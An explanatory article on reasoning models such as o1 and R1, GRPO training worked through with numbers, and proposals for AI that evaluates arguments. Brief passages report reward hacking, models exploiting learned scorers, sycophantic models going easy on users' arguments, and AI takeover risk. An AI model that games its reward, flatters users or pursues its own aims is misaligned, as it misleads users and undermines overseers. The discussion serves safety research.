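# Reasoning models and the automated evaluation of arguments

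## What is a reasoning model, and what does it mean to evaluate an argument?

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its working at length before it answers. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts are scored, and training changes those probabilities to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Both did far better than earlier models at competition mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

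Some people now hope that reasoning models can also evaluate arguments, which means judging how well a set of reasons supports or attacks a claim. Whether they can depends a good deal on how they are trained, especially on who or what does the scoring.

### Chain of thought and extra computation

Researchers call the intermediate working a chain of thought, and it is older than reasoning models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got ordinary models to produce one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only an answer, but worked through 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 when the example showed the working. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the technique more than doubled the scores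 of the largest models.

The model seems to benefit from the content of the written steps and from writing them before the answer, not merely from producing more text. Wei and colleagues tested this by having the model print a row of dots in place of the working, and separately by having it put the working after the answer. Neither did much better than an ordinary prompt. They also read 50 chains that ended in the right answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence. That number is small, but it becomes important once training rewards right answers.

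OpenAI trained o1 to reason through a chain of thought before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), which announced the model, says the training used large-scale reinforcement learning but doesn't specify the algorithm or the source of the rewards. It reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model at the time, solved about 12%. Human raters also compared o1-preview with GPT-4o on open-ended prompts. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview and marked o1 as deprecated.

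Accuracy rose with more training and with more computation when answering. The simplest way to use that extra computation is to produce a longer chain of thought. Another is to sample many answers and take the most common one, which raised o1's score on the AIME from 74% to 83% with 64 samples per problem. Using a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 samples raised it to 93%. Voting works here because all correct answers to an AIME problem are the same number. Sixty-four essays on whether eating meat is wrong would have no most common answer of this kind. One could count how many reach each conclusion, but that would ignore their arguments.

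Almost a year after o1 appeared, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated how much of the gain in reasoning models comes from reasoning training and how much from longer answers. On a few mathematics and science tests, the first reasoning models did about as well as their predecessors would have done with ten times the computation for pre-training, the initial, very expensive stage in which a model learns to predict text. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Epoch AI calls these figures highly uncertain and adds that benchmarks tend to use closed questions with easily checked answers, on which reasoning models do best.

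### How DeepSeek trained R1

The name for this kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published training recipe. Developers had previously trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The Tulu recipe replaced it with a short program that gives 10 points for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. About half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, and the rest were instructions with a constraint that a program can test. Adding the reward model's scores to the program's made the results noisier and no better on the mathematics test. Scores rose on the tasks used in training, but the average over all evaluations did not always rise.

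DeepSeek applied the idea on a much larger scale and published the details in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a version of which later passed peer review at *Nature*. The cleaner experiment in the paper is a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a base model straight from pre-training and trained it for 10,400 steps without showing it any human-written reasoning. In each step, the model answered each of 32 questions 16 times. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program gave it 1 if the answer matched a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, a compiler ran the answer against test cases. Answers that kept the working inside designated tags earned a second reward, with the same weight as the one for correctness, but DeepSeek did not score the working itself.

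During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, with more checking and backtracking, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. The model also mixed English and Chinese within a single answer and was mediocre at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems. R1's training adds a few thousand readable examples at the start, further training on ordinary text tasks, and a last round of reinforcement learning that includes rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. That last round raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of user preference, from 62.1 to 87.6, but raised AIME accuracy only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

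DeepSeek graded the two halves of R1's training differently. Helpfulness had no answer key, so DeepSeek had one of its own models compare pairs of answers and trained a reward model on the results. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final round, because using them for longer led to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing the task better.

DeepSeek also left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it considered their correctness hard to determine. Proofs are the part of mathematics most like arguments.

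### One training step with numbers

DeepSeek's method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method trains a second network, about as large as the model, to predict how well an answer will score, then compares the actual score with the prediction. GRPO needs no second network because it samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

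Suppose the question asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the model writes eight answers. Two end in 5,050 and six in something else. The checking program returns 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two correct answers lie 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each answer then gets an advantage:

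advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

For a correct answer this is 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73. For a wrong one it is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes every token of the two correct answers more probable and every token of the six wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these numbers. To keep one step from changing the model too much, the method caps how far a change in an answer's probability can count and adds a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

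The same sum for other outcomes looks like this.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | undefined | no such answer |

The formula strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a flaw, since dividing by each question's standard deviation weights questions unequally, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a variant that drops the division. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes that the formula gives zero divided by zero when all eight answers get the same mark, as in the last row. The training in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least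 one right and one wrong answer.

Without the checking program, the eight answers have no rewards, so the mean, the standard deviation and the advantages can't be calculated. If every answer were given the same mark, the standard deviation would be zero and the advantages would be undefined. Random marks would make the calculation possible, but over many steps they would carry no information about which answers are better. If the checker's answer key contained a wrong number, training would move the model towards that number just as efficiently as towards the right one.

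The formula needs scores that differ, but they can come from any source. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model. DeepSeek switched to fixed rules for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit learned scorers during long training runs. One can therefore also run the step on a normative question, which asks what ought to be done or valued, or more broadly on a conceptual question, one with no accessible answer key and no agreed method of settling it. For example, a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a model judge (a language model that scores other texts) can be used to score eight essays on whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Training will then steer the model toward the kind of essay that gets high scores.

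Another problem, even in mathematics, is that the reward depends on the final answer, whereas evaluating an argument means examining the steps that lead to it. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a chain of thought with a mistake in the middle gets full credit if it still ends in 5,050, while a good chain with a slip in its last line is penalized on every token.

The training also has side effects. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, says that models can become less likely to decline to answer and that their confidence can stop matching their accuracy. It argues that claimed gains in "reasoning" are provisional until experiments control for such effects. These faults are a problem in a model used to judge arguments, which should be able to indicate when it can't reach a verdict.

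### The parts of an argument

Someone at a bus stop might say, "The number 9 was late on each of the last four Mondays, and today is Monday, so it will be late today." The first two statements are premises and the last is the conclusion.

An argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. The argument about the number 9 bus is invalid, because the bus could be late on four Mondays and on time on the fifth. Changing the first premise to "the number 9 is late every Monday" makes the argument valid, but that premise is probably false. A valid argument can have false premises, so someone would still have to check the premises against the bus company's records.

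A premise is relevant if it bears on the conclusion. "The driver has a new uniform" may be true, but it gives no reason to expect a late bus. An argument's strength is how much its premises support the conclusion if they are true. Four late Mondays give some support and forty would give more, but news that the roadworks on the route ended yesterday would remove much of that support. Most arguments about policy, morals or disputed facts are, like the bus argument, invalid as stated, and the interesting question is how strong they are.

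An argument's quality is separate from whether its conclusion is true. If the number 9 is late today because of a flat tyre, the speaker's conclusion is correct, but the argument is neither better nor worse than before, even though a checker that looked only at the arrival time would give it full marks.

Premises also combine in different ways. *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms from argumentation theory. The record of late Mondays and the fact that today is Monday are *linked*, since neither supports the conclusion without the other. A report of an accident on the route would be a *convergent* premise, an independent reason that still supports the conclusion if the first one fails. The difference matters when criticising an argument, because refuting one linked premise defeats the whole inference.

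Gemechu and colleagues built a test of 112,212 questions on such structures, ran four models on it, and reported clear limitations. They had to make the test multiple choice to mark it automatically, so the model picks the missing premise or conclusion from a list. If the model wrote its own answer, several different premises might fill the gap equally well, and no program could determine which were acceptable.

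People hope an automated evaluator can do three jobs. Checking an argument means judging whether a text's premises support its conclusion, and identifying where the support fails. This often produces a critique, which is an argument against the text or its position. Steelmanning means stating the strongest case for a position, even one the speaker rejects. In the bus example, that might mean citing a year of records instead of the four Mondays. Auditing an analysis means searching a finished piece of reasoning, such as a scientific paper or a cost estimate, for errors and weak assumptions.

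The tasks involved in evaluating an argument differ in how much an answer key can help. An audit of a cost estimate may find an addition error, which anyone can confirm, or a doubtful assumption about interest rates, which takes judgement to assess. A program can check whether an argument is valid once somebody has translated it into formal logic, but there is no such procedure for checking its strength. An answer key helps least with steelmanning, because nobody has a definitive version of the best case for a view to compare an attempt against.

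### Automated assessment before reasoning models

Researchers tried to have computers assess arguments well before o1. The best-known system was IBM's Project Debater, built to debate human opponents live. IBM's researchers also collected crowd ratings of one- or two-sentence arguments and used them to train programs that predict which arguments people will rate highly. They roughly equated an argument's quality with how much raters liked it. This gives a usable number, but raters can like an argument whose premise is false.

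Other researchers built datasets of fallacies, which are arguments with flawed or deceptive reasoning. Some datasets covered only attacks on the person making the argument, while others covered a range of fallacies. A fallacy label is closer to an answer key than a popularity score is, but it only marks a flaw and doesn't measure how good a sound argument is.

Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024), in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, reviewed 83 papers from this field and found that two old obstacles remain. First, "quality" has many meanings. A 2017 survey counted 15, from logical cogency to rhetorical effectiveness. Second, readers disagree. In the review's example, from an online debate about censoring *Huckleberry Finn*, someone claims that Twain captured the everyday speech of the American Midwest. The claim is plainly relevant,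 but whether it persuades depends on the reader. Some of the studies reviewed found that the audience's personality or prior beliefs often mattered more than the wording. Others found that an argument's length predicts its rating, so a model trained on ratings may learn to judge length instead of quality.

By 2024 researchers were using general-purpose language models to rate arguments. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) had experts, novices and language models score 320 arguments on 15 dimensions of quality, with several versions of the prompt for the models. The work appeared a few months before o1, so it is limited evidence about current systems. A dataset of this kind can show how closely a model's scores agree with an expert's, but not whether the expert was right.

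## Why did reasoning models revive proposals for AI that evaluates arguments?

Proposals for AI that helps people weigh arguments are older than reasoning models. One of the most detailed came out on 23 August 2024, twenty days before o1-preview. OpenAI and DeepSeek then showed how fast models can improve at a skill when a program checks their answers, and people began to ask whether a similar method could work for ethics, politics and philosophy.

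### What the proposals ask for

The August 2024 proposal is Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle very advanced AI. "Epistemics" here means how people and institutions form beliefs. Finnveden wanted AI that is good at forecasting, policy analysis, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. He especially wanted governments and the leading AI companies to see what it could do, since their decisions will matter most if AI comes to do most economically important work.

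He thought this feasible partly because forecasts can be checked against events. Models could write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, other models could answer them, and a third set could mark the answers the next day. Questions about the next one to twelve months would produce less data, but enough to learn which kinds of reasoning tend to lead to good forecasts. Developers can't wait more than a year for answers, so for longer forecasts people would have to judge the reasoning themselves, using what they had learned from the shorter ones. If arguments from analogy had led to poor forecasts on six-month questions, for example, a judge could give them less weight on a twenty-year question.

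This method evaluates arguments by their track record. It is clever, but it becomes less reliable the further the question is from forecasting. An analogy that misleads people about elections might still be a good guide to whether fish matter morally, and there is no later event we could use to check.

Joe Carlsmith, who writes about philosophy and the future of AI, made a broader proposal in March 2025, six months after o1-preview and two months after R1. *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues for putting as much AI labour as possible into the alignment problem, the problem of making very capable AI systems behave as people intend. The AI would do much of a safety researcher's work, such as proposing ideas, criticising them, running experiments and interpreting the results. It would also help write and assess safety cases (arguments that a system is safe to develop or use) and cost-benefit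 analyses. Evaluating arguments is only part of this proposal, and the users would mostly be AI developers and safety researchers. Carlsmith thinks it is feasible on the very general ground that AI can increasingly do what human workers do, so any job one might have given to people is a candidate.

The proposal that deals most directly with arguments comes from researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In September 2025, a year after o1-preview, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues set out in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* to make models better at helping people with conceptual questions. They don't expect anyone to produce an answer key for such questions, but they think experts can rate the arguments, and that this is easier and less contentious than rating the conclusions.

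Their example is utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most good overall. Suppose Alice proposes it and Bob has two objections. The first is that in cases like the trolley problem, where saving several people means killing one, our moral reactions seem to depend on more than the consequences. The second is that utilitarianism runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. Someone with no settled view of utilitarianism can still see that the first objection is more central and that the second is harder to dispute. If Alice had limited her claim to finite cases, the second objection would be almost irrelevant.

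Cooper and colleagues admit that they have little theoretical support for the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. These observations seem right, but two philosophers can agree that an objection is important and still disagree completely about whether it succeeds.

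The latest proposal, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, was online by the start of April 2026, more than a year after R1. It discusses ways to help people work out what is true, such as forecasting tools, misinformation trackers and automated conceptual research. Forethought expects AI to do more and more of the work of building these tools, so anyone willing to pay for enough computation could quickly have strong versions.

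### Did o1 and R1 cause the renewed interest?

Finnveden's proposal came before o1 and R1. If those models had prompted these proposals, we would expect the proposals to come later and to give the models as a reason. Finnveden's proposal also lists earlier work, including two 2024 papers on forecasting with language models and Ozzie Gooen's writing on the same subject. Most of the proposals depend on an even older idea, that of deliberately speeding up helpful technologies relative to dangerous ones. Carlsmith traces the term for it, "differential technological development", to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002.

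Carlsmith's essay came after both models, but it argues from the growing supply and quality of AI labour in general, and would need few changes if OpenAI had never released o1. It refers readers to Finnveden for the idea that AI could improve collective judgement.

Cooper and colleagues begin with reasoning models' rapid progress on coding and mathematics, mainly to contrast it with questions that lack verifiable feedback. The success of o1 and R1 made this gap in progress more visible and gave people a reason to work on the neglected questions.

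The clearest sign of direct influence comes from academic argumentation theory. ARG-tech's *Do LLMs Reason?* presents seven papers from a 2025 conference and connects them to the excitement over o1 and R1. The researchers argue that reasoning put into words is an argument, so the theory of argument is a good place to start when asking whether language models reason. The new models did draw people to the subject, but as something to test, and using a model to judge other people's arguments is a further step.

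Forethought attributes the tools' increased plausibility to general progress. It says in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that the main bottleneck two years earlier was the quality of the underlying models. Many useful tools could now probably run on existing models, it says, and the bigger obstacle is that nobody has put in the work to build them. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it can't separate the effect of reasoning training from that of other improvements, because by then most of the best general models were reasoning models.

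Forethought qualifies the claim. It thinks most tools can become fairly useful by relying on the model's general good sense, but that making them excellent requires some way of telling good output from bad. Coding agents have one, which is part of why they are so good, but conceptual research doesn't. People are poor at telling on the spot whether a clarification really clarifies or just feels satisfying, so a model trained to produce what they find helpful could learn to be persuasive instead of right. The bottleneck may well have moved to development effort for tools that find sources or make short-term forecasts, but more development effort won't help much with a tool that compares the strength of moral arguments until somebody can tell when its answers are good.

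The word "revive" in the heading is only partly right. Proposals for AI that evaluates arguments already existed, and general progress made them more believable. Reasoning models made one version much more tempting, in which a skill learned on mathematics and code simply carries over to evaluating arguments.

### From finding bugs to judging arguments

None of these papers states that version in full, but the hope that reasoning models will judge arguments well seems to depend on something like the following.

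1. Reasoning models have learned to find errors in proofs and programs.
2. An argument about ethics, politics or disputed facts also has steps, and any of them can fail.
3. Finding a bad step in such an argument takes largely the same skill as finding one in a proof or program.
4. So reasoning models should be good at finding bad steps in arguments, or should become good at it with little extra work.
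5. Finding bad steps in arguments helps people reach better conclusions.
6. So reasoning models should help people reach better conclusions about ethics, politics and disputed facts.

Step 3 is the one that needs evidence. Step 1 is reasonably well supported. R1-Zero learned to check its own work, and WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* notes that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026. Doing mathematics well isn't quite the same as finding mistakes in someone else's, but the two are probably related. Step 2 is hard to deny. Cooper and colleagues defend something close to step 5 by pointing out that people usually reach philosophical conclusions by constructing and considering arguments.

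Step 3 has some support. Contradictions, circular reasoning and words that change meaning partway through cause trouble in both proofs and political essays. Even in programming, some of what models have got better at is hard to check automatically. A test can show that a program returns the right number, but not that the code is easy to read or that the overall design is sensible. If models improved at those things too, their skill may depend less on having checkable answers than one might think.

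But the skills also differ. Finnveden distinguishes "building", which includes coding and AI research, from "understanding", which includes forecasting, policy and philosophy. Building usually gets better feedback from the world, is better suited to precise mathematical models, divides more neatly into specialised parts and is less political. Finnveden says that all four differences have exceptions. Still, a programmer who suspects a bug can check by running the program, while someone who suspects that a comparison between prisons and schools is misleading has no equivalent test.

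A judge of arguments also has to know how much an error matters. A proof with a gap doesn't establish its theorem until someone fills the gap, but most policy arguments have many gaps and are still worth something. A model that applied the standards of proof-checking to a city's case for a new tram line would probably find a dozen real faults, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to build the line.

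The people who make these proposals mostly don't believe the strong form of step 3 either. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, say that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics, because training depends heavily on reliable feedback. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is optimistic about research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and more worried about conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. *LLMs for Alignment Research* reports a general impression, without systematic tests, that Anthropic's Claude is useful for programming but not for philosophy, and suggests that a shortage of training data for mathematical philosophy may be part of the reason.

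These authors believe models could become good at evaluating arguments if someone worked on it deliberately. In their 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues expect more powerful models to have more philosophical ability, but think it may take effort to bring out because the text that models learn from presumably contains both good and bad philosophy. Later training could weaken this ability. A model that has learned to please its users may go easy on their arguments, and one that has learned to be careful may be slow to question widely accepted ideas. In early tests with a simple prompt, the group found that letting models think before rating an argument didn't typically improve the ratings. This is some evidence against step 3, which implies that the kind of thinking that helps with mathematics should also help with evaluating arguments.

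### Why improve this skill before others?

The strategic case for speeding up AI's ability to judge arguments, even if it would arrive anyway as models improve, is that the order in which AI abilities arrive matters. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which help build still more capable ones. In the other, AI systems that are safe to use help people make the next systems safe, assess how dangerous they are and hold back development when necessary. If AI speeds up the first loop while the second still depends on a small number of people working at human speed, safety work falls behind.

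Carlsmith also describes a "sweet spot", a period in which AI systems are capable enough to help a great deal with safety but not yet capable enough to take power from humanity. This period may be very short or may not exist. One of his practical worries is that the abilities needed for safety work will arrive much later than those needed to automate AI research. Someone who shares that worry will want to develop the safety-relevant abilities sooner.

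The Redwood group thinks conceptual reasoning is one of the AI capabilities worth developing early. Cooper and colleagues argue that once models can do risk-reducing work as well as human experts, their output could far exceed what people produce unaided, so it matters a lot how early that happens relative to more dangerous capabilities. Much of this work has little empirical feedback, since nobody can run a hundred trials of handing a country's defence to an AI system and count how many went badly. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, which announces the group's data, gives the aim as getting useful AI help with conceptual safety research sooner, relative to how capable the models are in general.

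Another post from the same organisation, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, gives a related reason. It predicts that people will eventually have to hand over much of the management of AI risk to AI systems, and argues that this is safest when those systems are only slightly more capable than the job requires. That only works if such systems already have good judgement about questions nobody can check.

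Finnveden's reason is that he thinks most of the risk of AI takeover comes from avoidable mistakes by powerful people who don't want a takeover but underestimate the danger. He says his estimate of the risk would fall by more than half if he expected people to have reasonable beliefs about it. Forethought's 2026 article adds that people tend to stay with tools they already trust, so the quality of early tools could matter for a long time.

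Carlsmith accepts the strategic case but would start with safety research that is easier to check than conceptual reasoning. He would automate that research first and use the results to work out how to evaluate the rest. This approach starts where feedback is good, but doing a lot of checkable research quickly won't help if early conceptual mistakes send it in the wrong direction.

### The objection that better reasoning is dangerous too

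AI companies also want models that can handle messy questions without clear answers. AI research requires this kind of judgement, for example in deciding which experiment to run next or whether a surprising result means anything, and weak judgement is one reason AI systems are not better at it. A method that makes models better at philosophy might therefore make them better at building more capable AI. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* says that most research in the field has both safety and capability implications in practice, and Carlsmith lists speeding up AI capabilities as a further worry about his own proposal.

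Suppose that without any special effort, AI becomes useful for conceptual safety work in month 34 and dangerous in month 36.

| Effect of the work on conceptual reasoning | Useful help arrives | Danger arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 34 | Month 36 | 2 months |
| Mostly helps safety | Month 28 | Month 35 | 7 months |
| Helps both equally | Month 28 | Month 30 | 2 months |
| Mostly helps capabilities | Month 31 | Month 31 | None |

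The proposals are meant to produce the outcome in the second row. In the third, everyone has lost six months, which is easy to miss if one looks only at the gap. A treaty that takes 33 months to negotiate would be ready in time in the first two cases and too late in the third. Some safety work, like that treaty, can't go much faster however much AI helps.

The proposals' main reply is that developers can improve skills selectively. Finnveden's four differences between understanding and building were meant to support this, since work on one needn't help the other as much if the two call for different methods. *LLMs for Alignment Research* likewise suggests that models could become more helpful to safety research without advancing much in other respects. Philosophy looks like a better candidate than most skills, since being able to tell a good objection to utilitarianism from a bad one is of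 limited use in designing a faster training method.

Critics doubt that anyone can make AI better at philosophy without also improving its other abilities. Being good at philosophy may require being good at messy reasoning in general, and a technique that brings out one kind of reasoning may work on others. Chain-of-thought prompting looked like a modest trick in 2022, but it led to reasoning models. If a small safety team's methods are good enough to change what safety researchers can do with AI, other people will probably want to use them for something else, so the team's size is little reassurance that its work won't affect the frontier of AI.

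It is also unclear whether skill is what models lack. A model that flatters people or has aims of its own becomes more dangerous as it gets better at arguing, because it can build a better case for the wrong conclusion. People who think it is harder to make models trustworthy than skilled will prefer to fund alignment directly.

The reply about selective improvement is also hard to reconcile with the hope that skill at mathematics and code will extend to arguments. If learning to find bugs makes a model better at judging moral arguments, then learning to judge moral arguments would probably help it find bugs too. If the skills are separate enough to improve one without the other, then the success of o1 and R1 is weak evidence that models will soon be good judges of arguments. The reply and the hope could both be right if transfer runs mostly in one direction, perhaps because coding teaches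 more widely useful habits than philosophy does, but that would need evidence.

WX Blog complains that neither the Redwood project nor Forethought's calls for better strategic reasoning explain why the work would help safety more than it helps capabilities. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up that uses the Redwood group's data and was online by August 2026, promises a longer post on that question. WX Blog suggests measuring the effects. For example, when a model's probability estimates become more consistent, researchers could check whether it has also become more able or more inclined to deceive. They could also test a model on AI research tasks before and after it trains on rated arguments.

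## Does training on mathematics and code improve reasoning elsewhere?

Training a model on mathematics often raises its scores on other tasks, but the size and even the direction of the change depend on the model and the task. Some of the gains seem to come from learning to answer in the format a test requires. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on one kind of problem and compare its scores on other kinds before and after. These experiments give only indirect evidence about whether a model that can find a bad step in a proof can also find one in an argument, because every test they use has an answer key.

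### Training one model on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first audited over 20 reasoning models that anyone can download. Developers had trained some with reinforcement learning and others with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. The audit covered mathematics, "other reasoning" tasks such as programming and science questions, and "non-reasoning" tasks such as following instructions.

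In the main comparison of the two methods, all nine imitation models got worse at the non-reasoning tasks, while four of the five reinforcement-learning models got better. Nearly all the models of both kinds improved at the other reasoning tasks. But the models differed in their starting points, sizes and training data, so the audit can't show that the training method caused the difference.

Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been pre-trained, on 47,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. They trained another copy to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions to the same problems, after discarding any with wrong answers. Some of the scores, in per cent, were as follows.

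| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

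The two copies learned about the same amount of mathematics, but imitation damaged performance on other tasks far more. The score of 2.3% on HaluEval is too low to be explained by bad judgement alone. Each question requires a yes or no answer on whether a text contains invented information, so random guessing would get about half of them right. The model probably often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

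Huan and colleagues illustrate how this might happen with a request for a resignation email. They counted the tokens in each reply that the original model would have ranked differently, and found 14 in the reinforcement-learning model's reply and 158 in the imitation model's, many of them words like "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". The imitation model had learned to think aloud from its teacher, and did so even in a task that didn't call for it.

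### The Transferability Index

To compare models, Huan and colleagues calculate a Transferability Index. They take the relative gain on each test, which is the change in score divided by the starting score, and average it over a group of tests. They then divide by the same average for mathematics:

Transferability Index = (average relative gain on the group / average relative gain on mathematics) × 100

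An index of 100 would mean that scores in the group rose by the same proportion as scores in mathematics. Any index above zero counts as positive transfer.

For the reinforcement-learning model on non-reasoning tasks, the calculation starts from four tests.

| Test | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 182.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 14.0% |
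| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 9.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 1.2% |

The average relative gain is 51.6%. On the four mathematics tests, the gains were 328.5%, 308.6%, 45.4% and 21.1%, an average of 175.9%. The index is therefore 51.6 / 175.9 × 100 = 29.3.

Nearly nine-tenths of that figure comes from CoQA, where the model gained 18 points from a starting score of 10, which counts as a 182% gain. Without CoQA, the average relative gain is 8.2% and the index is 4.6, which is still positive but much lower than 29.3. A model of this size probably understood the CoQA passages better than its starting score of 10% reflects, and it may have learned mainly to answer questions about them in a form that the test accepts.

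The index for other reasoning tasks has a similar problem, and some of the printed figures are wrong. Huan and colleagues give the reinforcement-learning model an average of 60.0 on these tasks, but its four scores average 51.0. They print an index of 79.6 for this model and 68.6 for the imitation model. Recalculating from the individual scores gives 83.9 and 85.7, which puts the imitation model slightly ahead.

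Both of those figures depend heavily on ACPBench, a planning test on which the original model scored only 10.7. Without ACPBench, the index falls to 15.0 for reinforcement learning and to about −0.5 for imitation. Reinforcement learning again does better than imitation, but most of the apparent transfer disappears.

A model can also get a high index by learning little mathematics, because the gain in mathematics is the denominator. Huan and colleagues trained another imitation model on solutions without the teacher's long thinking. It improved much less at mathematics than the other two, and its index for other reasoning tasks was 741.5. The raw scores are a better guide, and they support the modest conclusion that reinforcement learning on mathematics made the model trained that way better at programming and science questions and did little harm elsewhere.

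### The same data with a different model

Even that conclusion may hold for only one model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 12B, trained both in the same way on 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' data, and tested them on 14 tasks outside mathematics. On eight of the 14, one model's score rose and the other's fell. Some of the scores are below.

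| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

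The comparison is imperfect. The Qwen model came straight from pre-training, whereas Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, so Qwen had more to gain from learning how to present an answer. Gemma also improved by only two points on MATH500, so it had less new mathematical skill to carry over to other tasks. Still, someone who had seen only the Qwen results would have wrongly predicted the direction of Gemma's change more than half the time.

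The new results also differ from those of Huan and colleagues for the same Qwen model. In the earlier experiment, the model improved slightly at following instructions and spotting invented facts, but in this one it got worse at both. With CoQA again excluded, the average relative change on the other three non-reasoning tests is only about −0.6%. The original model scored 54.3 on ACPBench this time instead of 10.7, which is further reason to think that the low starting score in the earlier experiment had more to do with prompting or scoring than with an inability to plan.

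One of the errors on HaluEval came in a task similar to evaluating an argument. The model is given background information, a question and a proposed answer, and has to judge whether the answer contains anything false. In this case, the question was whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. According to the background, *Arthur's Magazine* ran from 1844 to 1846, and the proposed answer was *First for Women*. Qwen correctly flagged the answer as false before training, but accepted it after training on mathematics. This is only one case, but both replies were in the right format, so formatting can't explain the change.

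### How training could help one task and hurt another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the mixed results by treating each answer as two steps, in which the model picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics makes the model more likely to pick strategies that worked on the training problems and less likely to pick others. This shift spreads to other tasks, especially those that the model represents internally in a similar way to the training problems.

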